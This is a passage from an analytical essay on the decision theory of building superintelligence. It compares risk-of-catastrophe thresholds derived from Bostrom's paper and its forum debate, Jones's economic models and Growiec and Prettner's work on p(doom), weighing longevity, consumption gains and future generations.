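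Millions of young adults already have an annual death rate of 0.07%, which supports the argument by showing that human bodies can maintain that condition for some years. An effective treatment would also be easy to recognise. Among 10,000 people aged 90, more than a thousand would normally die within a year, but only about seven would die if they had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Confirming that the rate stays so low would take centuries, but with a 3% discount rate those later centuries hardly affect the verdict.

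No existing treatment comes close to ending ageing, and Bostrom himself said in the forum discussion that technical progress in longevity medicine has so far been slow. The body may also need many separate repairs, each with its own trials. It seems reasonable to conclude that a superintelligence with good aims would probably find ways to extend healthy life considerably, but it is much less certain that it would end ageing for everyone soon after launch.

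Uncertainty about whether rejuvenation would work matters little without discounting, since even a one-in-ten chance of 1,400-year lives gives a threshold of 77%. At a 3% discount rate, with quality unchanged, the threshold is 28.3% for an even chance of the benefit and only 7.3% for a one-in-ten chance. Someone who discounts the future therefore needs fairly strong evidence that rejuvenation would work, and most of the available evidence is theoretical.

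Medicine might also make progress without superintelligence. One commenter on Bostrom's paper complained that it doesn't estimate how likely this is, although biotechnology might save many people who are now 30 or 40. The paper considers lower ordinary mortality, but mainly to see how it would change the best launch date. If ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the threshold would be 94.3% without discounting and 27.7% with a 3% discount rate. If medicine alone lowered the death rate to 0.07%, longer life would give people no reason to launch.

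### Do years beyond seventy count?

All these figures assume that people want the extra years. Bostrom considers an opposing view that he calls "full cup", which holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. He distinguishes it from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which is often the claim that people who die early miss the share of life that others get. If everyone began living to 500, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years, but the full-cup threshold would stay at about seventy.

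If years after seventy count for nothing, a 33-year-old who would live to 73 without superintelligence and to 1,433 with it has 37 years that count either way. Success then brings no benefit, so the threshold is zero. If success also made life twice as good, the threshold would be 50%.

The result changes quickly if later years have even a little value. Without discounting, if each year after seventy counts one-tenth as much as an earlier one, success is worth 173 years, compared with 37.3 for abstaining, and the threshold is 78.5%. If each counts one-hundredth as much, the threshold is still 26.9%. The common feeling that life after seventy is worth less therefore does little to justify abstention, unless those years are worth almost nothing even in perfect health.

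Bostrom replies that people who find the view attractive are probably thinking of the usual problems of old age, such as illness, pain, loneliness and the loss of abilities. A person of 90 with a young body, whose friends and family could also expect to live for centuries, would not face these in the same way. He asks why extra years should stop being valuable to such a person merely because seventy years have passed since their birth. This is a persuasive argument against a fixed limit, since a person's enjoyment of life does not seem to depend on when they were born.

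He also appeals to the 1998 study in which most hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up very little time for better health. The people who might have to make decisions for these patients systematically underestimated this reluctance. When researchers asked the surviving patients again a year later, they would give up even less. This is good evidence against the idea that very old people place little value on staying alive. But the study concerns the next year of life, and only survivors could answer the second time, so it doesn't show whether a 300-year-old would still value another century.

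A different objection is that most people don't care about extreme longevity. A commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that societies give it no priority, and asked how the trade-off would look if life extension had essentially no value. If we leave the death rate unchanged in the formula, so that the only benefit of launching is a better quality of life, the threshold is 1 − q₀/q₁ at any discount rate. That is zero if life is no better, 50% if it is twice as good and 90% if it is ten times as good.

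Haggstrom expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, so this is a guess, though many readers will probably share the reaction. The diminishing value of extra years can't easily explain this refusal. A 33-year-old who lives to 1,000 has 967 years left instead of 40, and a risk threshold of 1% would require a γ of about 0.997, compared with the 0.15 to 0.35 that Bostrom takes from health economics.

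A more likely explanation is that people asked about the end of the world don't think only of their own remaining years. Haggstrom says he cares about future generations, and he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Neither concern depends on how many years people would gain, so no choice of m, q, ρ or γ can represent either one.

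## Measuring the benefit in consumption

Economists who write about advanced AI mostly focus on growth, which would make people richer but would not necessarily make them live longer. Wealth alone usually justifies far less risk than a cure for ageing would, because each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the one before, while someone who dies loses all of their dollars, including the first and most valuable ones.

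### What a year of life is worth

An extra $10,000 a year can transform the life of someone living on $10,000, but someone living on $1 million would barely notice it. Jones (2025) remarks in the slide deck *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. People who already live well need more years to enjoy it.

Here γ applies to consumption. To weigh consumption against death, we also need to know how good an ordinary year is compared with being dead. Economists infer this from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones uses that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Americans consume about $40,000 per person a year, so a year of life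 is worth about six years of consumption, or v = 6.

The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year with consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) converts well-being into dollars, and dividing by c converts dollars into years of consumption. If every dollar were equally useful, v would be 1, and a year of life would be worth what a person spends in it. In practice, v is much higher because the dollars that buy food and shelter matter far more than the last ones spent.

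Jones uses the standard formula u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), with death at zero. If we set today's American consumption at 1 and choose the constant ū to make v equal to 6, we get three simple curves:

- log utility (γ = 1): u = 6 + ln c
- γ = 2: u = 7 − 1/c
- γ = 3: u = 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

On all three curves, a year of life at today's consumption has a value of 6. As consumption grows, the log curve rises without limit, but the curve for γ = 2 never passes 7 and the one for γ = 3 never passes 6.5.

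### A one-shot example

Suppose a technology either kills everyone at once or permanently raises everyone's consumption, without changing how long they live. The threshold is then

p* = 1 − u(now)/u(after)

If consumption doubles and γ = 2, each year after success is worth 6.5, so the threshold is 1 − 6/6.5 = 7.7%. The table repeats the calculation for larger gains.

| Consumption after success | p*, log utility | p*, γ = 2 | p*, γ = 3 |
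|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 55 times | 40.0% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| 1 million times | 69.7% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

Under log utility, a large enough rise in consumption would justify any risk short of certain death. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most one in seven, and a tenfold rise already justifies a risk nearly that high. For any γ above 1, this ceiling is 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v), where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The one-in-seven figure assumes v = 6, and with the same v the ceiling is 25% at γ = 1.5. At γ = 2, the ceiling would also be 25% if v were 3, and it would be 7.7% if v were 12.

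The three curves give fairly similar values for a doubling of consumption but completely different values for a millionfold rise. As with very long lives, studies of ordinary choices can't show which curve is right at that scale.

The scale also limits how much better wealth alone could make life. Bostrom's tables include cases where life after superintelligence is twice or ten times as good as it is today. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption would make a year only one-sixth better. Under log utility (γ = 1), consumption would have to rise about 400-fold to double the value of a year. Anyone who expects life to be twice as good must be assuming either a γ close to or below 1, or benefits that money doesn't capture, such as better health or more freedom.

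### Running a dangerous AI for a limited time

In Jones's simpler model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by a fraction g each year and has a probability δ of killing everyone each year. In the model, all the growth and risk happen at once. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption from then on.

One more year of use costs each person a probability δ of losing their future, and every year of that future is worth v years of consumption. In return, consumption is higher by a fraction g in every year of that future. The length of the future cancels out, so another year of use is worthwhile as long as

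δ × v(c) ≤ g

To give AI the benefit of the doubt, Jones sets growth at 10% a year, against the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years. He tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%, which he describes as "completely made up". At 1%, v is initially 6, so the risk from an extra year is equivalent to losing 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, while growth adds 10%. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. They should stop when v reaches 10, because the loss then equals the gain.

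Under log utility, v is 6 + ln c, so it reaches 10 when ln c is 4 and consumption is about 55 times today's level. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% growth, a 55-fold rise takes 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.01 × 40) = 67%, so people with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. People would stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

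The rows for 1% and 2% below are Jones's results, and the other two apply his formula. Each entry gives how long it is best to use the technology and the total risk of extinction.

| Yearly risk, δ | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5% | 5.7 years, 3% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% | 2.4 years, 2% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 10% | 0.9 years, 1% | 0.5 years, 1% |
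| 2% | never | never | never |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss in the first year is worth 12% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so nobody should start. Starting is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. This threshold is the same for every γ, because all three curves give a year of life today the same value. In this model, γ therefore affects only how long to run the AI. A safer AI can also lead to a higher total risk. Under log utility, halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% raises the accepted chance of extinction from 33% to 50%, because people would run the AI for a century longer.

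The 33% is the total risk that gives the best average result, a value of 0.67 × 10 = 6.7 for each year, compared with 6 for never starting. The go/no-go threshold is 40%, the highest risk that people with log utility would accept if their only choice were between a 55-fold rise in consumption and no rise.

### Rich people have more to lose

Because v rises with consumption, people with different incomes should disagree about AI even if they share the same γ. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says people in poorer countries may tolerate more risk because an extra thousand dollars is worth more to them. At γ = 2, people with half the American level of consumption have a v of 2.5. They would accept a yearly risk of 2%, which Americans should refuse, and run the AI for more than five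 years, for a total risk of about 10%.

The direction of this result is believable, but the formula fails for very poor people. At γ = 2, u = 7 − 1/c is negative when consumption is below one-seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, implying that such a life is worse than death. At γ = 3, this happens below about $11,100. Jones notes that living standards in the least developed countries are about one-fiftieth of the American level, and people there plainly want to go on living. He also mentions the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that v should perhaps never fall below 1, since people would give up their consumption to stay alive, as they can't consume anything if they die. Because the curve is fitted to average Americans, it can't be used to determine how much risk the world's poorest people should accept.

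### A single gamble

Jones's richer model is a true go/no-go choice. Adopting the AI kills everyone immediately with some probability. If it doesn't, consumption grows faster and people may also live longer. Jones calls the highest acceptable risk δ*, which is the same thing as p*:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

U adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each future date, giving later dates less weight. Three rates determine the weight. Impatience (ρ) and deaths (m) reduce it, while births (b) increase it because they add people who can enjoy the future. Together they give an effective discount rate r = ρ − b + m. For γ above 1, and per person alive today,

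U = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)]

The first term is the value of a future in which everyone already has infinite consumption. The second is what people lose because their consumption is still finite, and it shrinks as growth speeds up.

Jones assumes 2% growth and a death rate of 1% a year without AI, with ρ − b = 1%, so r is 2%. At γ = 2 the future without AI is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With 10% growth it is worth 350 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%. His results for all the cases are:

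| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When AI brings infinite consumption at once but no change in the death rate, Jones's equation (8) gives the cutoff as

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

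where g₀ is growth without AI. At γ = 2 this is 1/7 × 1/(1 + 0.02/0.02) = 1/7 × 1/2 = 7.1%. The 1/7 is the ceiling from the one-shot example. Ordinary growth then halves it, because at 2% a year consumption doubles every 35 years anyway, and people who decline the gamble will also become rich if they wait. At γ = 3 the two fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, which gives 2.6%.

Jones told SIEPR that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity", meaning infinite consumption. That is nearly right at γ of 2 or 3, where the cutoffs for the two cases differ by a few percentage points or less. It is badly wrong near log utility, where the cutoff jumps from 35% for 10% growth to 93% for a singularity. At γ of 1 or lower, people should accept any risk short of certain annihilation in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers a γ above 1, which is common in macroeconomics.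 That judgement is reasonable, but it means choosing γ partly for the verdict it produces.

These figures come from Jones's 2023 working paper. In the published version, *The AI Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), he asks the same question with the same two possible outcomes. His August 2025 slides give the published risk cutoffs as 33% under log utility, "2% or less" at γ of 2 or 3, and 25% at γ = 3 if AI halves the death rate. These mostly agree with the working paper, but 2% fits only γ = 3. At γ = 2, the working paper's cutoff is 4.9% with fast growth and 7.1% with infinite consumption. SIEPR's article gives 4% as the risk people would accept before any gain in life expectancy. "A few per cent" is therefore a fair summary for γ = 2, and the argument does not depend on the exact figure.

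### Longer life and extinction are in the same units

Halving the death rate raises the cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%. Most of that comes from longer life alone, because the cutoff would be 25.8% if AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%.

Jones explains that mortality gains are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both change a person's chance of being alive, so we can compare them directly. Consumption gains must first be converted into utility, and each increase in consumption adds less utility than the last. Suppose an AI lowers the ordinary risk of death from 1% a year to 0.5% but adds a 0.3% yearly risk of extinction. A person's total risk falls from 1% to 0.8%, so they are better off regardless of γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. This comparison treats dying of cancer and dying along with everyone else as equally bad, which many people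 reject.

Halving deaths lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, so a constant stream of well-being is worth 1/0.015 = 66.7 years instead of 1/0.02 = 50. That alone gives a threshold of 1 − 50/66.7 = 25%. Growth raises the threshold slightly, and by less as γ rises, so the thresholds for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are very similar once people live longer.

Jones's assumptions about longevity are modest in some respects. A death rate of 1% a year without AI implies a life expectancy of 100 years, and halving the rate raises life expectancy to 200. If the death rate started at 2.5%, closer to what the average living person can expect, halving it would give a cutoff of 40% at γ = 2. If it started at Jones's 1% but fell to Bostrom's 0.07% after success, the cutoff would be almost 50%.

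The weak point is the assumption that fast growth and longer life come together. Jones says that an AI able to raise growth to 10% would "surely" also reduce deaths. It probably would to some extent, but halving the death rate of the whole population would take far more than curing one or two diseases. If fast growth brought only a 50% chance of halving the death rate, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 18.7%.

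### Giving the future more weight

When people care more about the distant future, extinction destroys more of what they value. If AI brings only wealth, this lowers the acceptable risk. Jones reduces ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which cuts the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%. At γ = 2 with infinite consumption, equation (8) then gives an acceptable risk of 1/7 × 1/(1 + 0.02/0.0055) = 3.1%, down from 7.1%. As the effective rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because ordinary growth will eventually make people very rich without AI, and a patient society loses little by waiting for it.

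If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. The effective discount rate is still 0.55% without AI but falls to 0.05% with it, so the future with AI counts for about eleven times as much. That benefit ratio alone gives a cutoff of about 91%, which is why the cutoff is also 91% at γ = 3.

The 91% figure depends heavily on how close the effective rate is to zero. The same formula gives 52% if ρ − b is zero and 68% if it is −0.25%. The result also depends on population growth. If births are 1% a year, the population is stable without AI, but halving the death rate makes it grow by 0.5% a year forever. That growth almost cancels the discounting, and much of the benefit comes from additional people.

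Jones answers this worry with an example in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed time. Without discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the total value of the future, so society should accept a risk of up to 50%. The example supports his main point that caring about future generations can make a gamble on longer life more attractive, because those generations would live longer too. But the highest acceptable risk in the example is 50%, not 91%, so the constant birth rate matters more than he suggests.

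### Growiec and Prettner's much lower cutoffs

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study a wider set of disasters and reach a far more cautious verdict. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their account, growth explodes only if people hand over the main decisions to it, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Handing over those main decisions also creates the danger.

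After such a takeover, people do well only if the AI has the right aims and can correct them as circumstances change. Growiec and Prettner describe five ways this can fail. The AI's aims might give no weight to human welfare. They might leave out something people need, such as fresh water, or include something lethal. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up until they kill everyone, or the AI might stop working after people depend on it. Some of these disasters happen at once and others only after decades, whereas in Jones's single gamble everyone who survives the first moment is safe.

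They compare 1.75% growth without a takeover with growth of 5% to 40% after one. Their main case has 30% growth, a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 1.5 (they write it as θ). Their limits for that case and two other values of γ are:

| What a society would accept | Log utility | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of immediate extinction | 45.4% | 0.28% | 0.00115% |
| Earliest date for certain extinction | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
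| Highest yearly risk, if it rises with consumption towards a limit | 1.65% | 0.0088% | 0.000036% |

(One passage of their paper gives 0.0028% for immediate extinction at γ = 1.5, but their detailed results and their summary both give 0.28%.)

In a harsher version, the yearly risk rises without limit as consumption grows, and a society with a γ of 1.5 or 2 should essentially never adopt the AI. In the main case, a society with a γ of 0.7 should accept any immediate risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people with a realistic γ, which they take to be above 1, would tolerate very little risk.

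This finding agrees with Jones in direction, but its numbers are thousands of times lower at γ = 2. The gap comes mainly from how the two papers value being alive, and it is too large for different growth and discount rates to explain. Jones fixes the value of a year of life at six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead give life zero value at a subsistence level of consumption and measure all consumption as a multiple of that level. At γ = 2 their formula becomes u = 1 − 1/C, so even infinite consumption can justify a risk of no more than 1/C, where C is today's multiple.

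Their cutoffs imply that C is about 47,000, which is what one would get by taking subsistence to be about a dollar a year. With this C and γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. For an average American that is $17 million, compared with the $250,000 that Jones derives from the prices people put on small risks. At γ = 2, the implied value is nearly $1.9 billion. The last column below keeps their growth and discount rates but sets v to 6.

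| γ | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | v implied by it | Cutoff with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 11 | 58.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

The cutoffs still fall as γ rises, but to 16% or 8% rather than to "almost no risk." One could defend a higher subsistence level instead of v = 6. At one-fiftieth of today's consumption, the cutoffs would be 8.8% for γ = 1.5 and 1.1% for γ = 2. Either way, the extreme caution in the original figures comes mostly from the choice of zero point, which the evidence on what people pay for safety does not support.

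Growiec and Prettner also leave longer life out of their calculations. They acknowledge that AI might reduce other dangers, but reply that it might also increase them, and that humanity would probably last for thousands of years or more without it. This reply addresses other threats to the species, but not Jones's argument, which is about ordinary deaths. Those are certain for an individual within decades, and including them raises Jones's cutoffs above 25% when γ is 2 or 3.

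Their results on patience match Jones's more closely than their text suggests. They write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk. This holds under log utility, where the cutoff rises from 45% to 69% as the discount rate falls from 3% to 1%. At γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the cutoff from 0.28% to 0.22%, and a discount rate of 0.2% lowers it to 0.08%. The cutoff also falls with patience in Jones's cases without longer life.

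Growiec and Prettner note that both models use a single number, γ, to describe how people feel about risk and how willing they are to let consumption vary over time. This is a limitation because one γ can't represent someone who would happily save hard now for a richer old age but refuse to gamble with extinction. They suggest that future work should use preferences that separate the two attitudes.

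### Paying to lower the risk

We can also ask what people should pay to reduce the catastrophe probability, rather than taking it as fixed. In a March 2025 draft, Jones again values a life at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

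In the August slides, Jones also considers whether the money would reduce the risk. In the baseline case, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He then varies the inputs in 10 million simulations, with an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averages about 8% of GDP over the period before the risk arrives. In a third of the simulations it is zero, because the risk is too small or the spending achieves too little. He counts only the people alive today, so the result doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

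Growiec and Prettner find an even greater willingness to pay. Under log utility, people facing a 10% chance of immediate extinction should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove it. The economy in that case grows by 30% a year, so even after this sacrifice, their consumption returns to its starting level in only about seven years and keeps growing.

Spending on safety can also change a go/no-go verdict. Suppose γ is 2, AI would bring 10% growth without lengthening lives, and the risk is 5.5%. Jones's cutoff is 4.9%, so society should abstain. If spending a year's GDP over a decade removed a quarter of the risk, as in his baseline, the risk would fall to about 4.1%. The cost would lower the cutoff only to about 4.6%, so adopting the AI would then be better.

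## Deciding whose welfare counts

Most of the thresholds so far are for an average person with 40 years left to live. People aged 20 and 80 have different amounts to lose, so the largest risk worth taking for their own sake also differs. Counting people who haven't been born yet can raise or lower the threshold far more.

### Old and young, sick and healthy

Suppose success would give everyone 20 extra years. Someone with 10 years left would then have 30, and would break even at a catastrophe risk of 1 − 10/30 = 66.7%. Someone with 60 years left would have 80, and would break even at 25%. At a risk of 40%, the first person would gain eight years on average and the second would lose twelve.

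If success means 1,400 years of life for everyone, the two thresholds are 99.3% and 95.7%, so the two people disagree only about a technology that is almost certain to kill them. Discounting future years widens the disagreement. At 3% a year, 10 certain years are worth 8.6 of today's years, 60 certain years are worth 27.8, and a 1,400-year life is worth 32.6. The thresholds become 73% and 15%. The young person's threshold falls further because the 60 years they already expect hold most of the discounted value of a 1,400-year life.

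Poor health raises the threshold much as old age does. With a 20-year gain, a healthy person with 40 years left has a threshold of 33.3%. If illness makes each of their present years worth only half a healthy one, and success would cure them, the threshold is 1 − (0.5 × 40)/60 = 66.7%, the same as for a healthy person with 10 years left.

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. He says the same of people with high discount rates, but in his own results a high discount rate favours an earlier launch only if life afterwards is much better. In a now-or-never choice, a high discount rate always lowers the maximum risk of catastrophe worth accepting, because the years at risk come sooner than the years to be gained.

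Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. This gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can be more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poorer people also have more to gain from higher consumption. Both points favour a higher threshold for them, provided that the benefits reach them.

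### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours going ahead earlier, because the worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or sick may die before the risk falls.

In a hypothetical population, 60% of people have 60 years left to live and 40% have 10, for an average of 40. If the technology gives everyone 20 more years, the risk threshold for the whole population is 33.3%. The threshold rises to 38.9% if each year of life counts double for the people with only 10 left.

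This result depends on whether the badly off are those with the fewest years left, which favours the old, or those who have lived the fewest years so far, which favours the young. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim.

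He prefers to compare total lifespans. In rich countries this also tends to favour older people, because children can expect decades of medical progress. He estimates that people aged about 80 have the shortest expected total lifespan in those countries. The pattern is less clear in poor countries because many infants die.

These measures all depend on how people would fare without the technology. A prioritarian could instead consider who does worst in each possible outcome. In a catastrophe that is the young, who die after the shortest lives. Suppose the people with 60 years left are 20 years old and those with 10 left are 75, and value each life at the square root of its total length, so that an extra year matters more in a short life. The population's threshold then falls from 33.3% to 26.4%. If people live 1,400 more years after success, it falls from 97.1% to 90.9%. So priority for the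 worse off does not reliably favour going ahead, and it can favour abstaining when the benefit is modest.

### When a total and a vote disagree

At a 30% risk of catastrophe, people with 60 years left lose four years on average, and people with 10 years left gain eleven. The population gains an average of two years per person, but the 60% who have 60 years left would do better to vote no.

When everyone stands to gain the same number of years, the expected total depends on the mean number of years left, while a majority vote depends on the median. Here the mean is 40 and the median is 60. Building therefore raises the expected total at risks up to 33.3%, but a majority would vote for it only at risks up to 25%. If most people were old, a majority could approve a risk that reduced the expected total. Children have the most years to lose and can't vote, so any real election would give extra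 influence to people with fewer years left.

People also care about their relatives. Suppose a grandmother with 10 years left and a grandson with 60 each value the other's years as much as their own. If the technology would give each of them 20 more years, both have a threshold of 1 − 70/110 = 36.4%, down from 66.7% for her and up from 25% for him. Bostrom likewise expects concern for grandchildren and concern for grandparents to roughly cancel out across a population. But that argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

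### Adding people who do not exist yet

The analysis so far counts only the interests of existing people, which is a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts people who might exist later. Let W be the value of all their lives, in years per person now alive. If Earth's population stayed at eight billion for the next thousand years, W would be roughly 1,000.

Extinction destroys W as well as the lives of the living. If a successful launch leaves W as it was, the threshold is

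p* = 1 − (40 + W)/(1,400 + W)

The threshold is 56.7% at W = 1,000 and 1.3% at W = 100,000. It falls because the possible loss grows with W, while the gain to living people stays at 1,360 years.

W could be much larger. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ more people could live on this planet. At 80 years each, that is about 100 million years of life for every person alive today, and the threshold falls to about one in 74,000. But few people give future lives full weight. For someone who counts each future year as 1% of a present one, a W of 100,000 shrinks to 1,000 and the threshold returns to 56.7%.

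The formula also assumes that the technology affects the future only by risking its destruction. The next table gives results without that assumption. Its first column gives W without the technology, and the others give p* for different effects of success on W.

| W without the technology | W unchanged | 10% larger | Doubled | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56.7% | 58.4% | 69.4% | 90.9% |
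| 10,000 | 11.9% | 19.0% | 53.1% | 90.1% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 10.2% | 50.3% | 90.0% |

When W is large, the welfare of living people hardly affects the result. The threshold is close to 1 − W₀/W₁, where W₀ is the value of the future without the technology and W₁ is its value if the technology succeeds. This is the ordinary rule applied to humanity's future instead of a person's remaining life. Jones's patient society, which accepts a 91% risk when AI also halves the death rate, is a similar case.

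A technology could lengthen humanity's future by reducing other dangers. If nuclear war, pandemics and other threats add up to a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years. If success cut that risk to 0.01%, humanity could expect to last 10,000 years, and the threshold would be 90.9%. Someone who cares mainly about future people might therefore support building at a risk of 80% or oppose it at 2%, depending on how they think success would affect the long run.

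Success could also shrink W. Suppose the Earth can support only eight billion people at a time. If everyone lives for 1,400 years, there is less room for children, and the total number of years lived stays the same. If every year counts equally, longer life then brings no benefit, and the threshold is zero unless life also gets better. A commenter on Bostrom's paper compares ten happy people who never age with a society of ten happy people that replaces its members through birth and death. The two societies are equally good on an impersonal view that counts years, but the first is far better for the ten people alive at the start.

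So the impersonal view does not by itself settle a now-or-never choice. It usually supports caution because there is a third option, waiting, and a delay of a few decades takes up very little of a long future.

### A 10% chance that everyone dies

A 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of one person in ten both have an expected death toll of 800 million. Jones's model treats them alike because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Bostrom also treats them alike in his footnote on the expected share of humanity killed.

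This is correct for living people's average years of life. If the survivors live for 1,400 years, both cases average 1,260 years per person. But survivors can have children, and at W = 10,000 the chance of extinction removes a further 1,000 expected years per living person. At that value of W, the model favors building only if the chance of extinction is below 11.9%, but the limit for the share of people killed is still 97.1%, assuming that the survivors' descendants eventually restore the population.

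The commenter who objected to that footnote on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted his paper, calls the two cases "deals". The first deal is a chance of extinction, and the second is certain death for a fixed share of people. The commenter argues that the first is worse to anyone who cares about future generations, and that such a person should reject both because the second is plainly horrible.

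The commenter also tries to remove other differences between the deals. A lottery could choose the victims, so that everyone faced the same risk. It could choose whole groups of family and friends, so that fewer people lost someone they loved. Bostrom replies that a lottery makes people's chances equal but leaves their outcomes radically unequal, which matters to some egalitarians. The commenter admits overlooking this, but doubts that it is enough to defend the first deal.

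The first step of the argument works for anyone who expects the future to be good and gives it some weight. The second step is weaker, because much of the horror of the second deal may come from imagining someone deliberately killing the losers. A fairer version would involve a side effect that kills people at random. The two deals also spread the risk differently, since a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance that nobody dies, whereas the other deal always kills 800 million people. Someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcome would choose the certain loss, while someone who most wants everyone to survive might choose the gamble. The expected number of deaths can't represent either preference.

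Ordinary opinion does not clearly support treating extinction as a special case. Another commenter quotes a survey by Schubert and colleagues, who report that "participants do not find human extinction uniquely bad" when asked in the most straightforward way. But people may answer differently when a question reminds them of the generations that would never live.

### What people want besides a long life

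Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects in the same discussion that a count of life-years leaves out other things ordinary people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agrees that people want these things, but replies that AI could explain the world to them better than anyone does now. He leaves the wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis of extinction risk.

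The last part of that reply is too hasty, because a living person's wish for humanity to continue is a wish of someone who exists, and a person-affecting view that respects people's goals should count it. Suppose each living person values humanity's survival as much as k extra years of their own life. In the formula, k plays the same role as W. At k = 40, the threshold falls from 97.1% to 94.4% with 1,400-year lives, and from 33.3% to 20% with a 20-year gain. Lowering the threshold to 10% with 1,400-year lives would require a k of about 12,200. A parent who would give up 40 years of life to save humanity has a k of at least 40, but we can't tell from this how much higher it is.

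Commenters disagree about how much people care about future generations. One cites falling birth rates, and greenhouse gas emissions that keep rising after decades of debate, as signs that people care little. A critic of the paper replies that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years. The critic is also confident that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived a happy life, even though this would be no loss under a model that counts only living people's years.

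Bostrom responds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on climate change or nuclear waste, and often leave debts to later generations. This is good evidence that people value future generations less than themselves, but they can still care a great deal about extinction. The infertility example is therefore a serious objection to counting life-years alone, even though it rests on a guess about how people would answer.

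The person-affecting view also has supporters. One commenter complains that once a calculation includes more than 10²³ potential people, the billions now alive barely affect the result. The commenter would reject any moral theory with that implication, even if AI were more dangerous than they believe. Another denies that the view is selfish, saying that many people who hold it care deeply about helping others but doubt that creating new happy people is the altruistic thing to do while existing people suffer. This second commenter still opposes launching superintelligence soon, so a person can hold the view without accepting Bostrom's verdict.

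The first supporter also says that blocking a cure harms the patients who would have received it. An opponent replies that the patients only miss a benefit, just as nobody is harmed when a scientist retires a year before discovering a cure. The supporter answers that stopping a surgeon by force is different from declining to operate. The dispute matters because the model gives a death from a failed launch the same weight as a death the technology could have prevented. Doubling the weight of deaths from a failed launch has the same effect as setting k at 40. This changes the threshold little if people would gain 1,360 years, but a lot if they would gain 20.

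### Would earlier generations have gambled everything?

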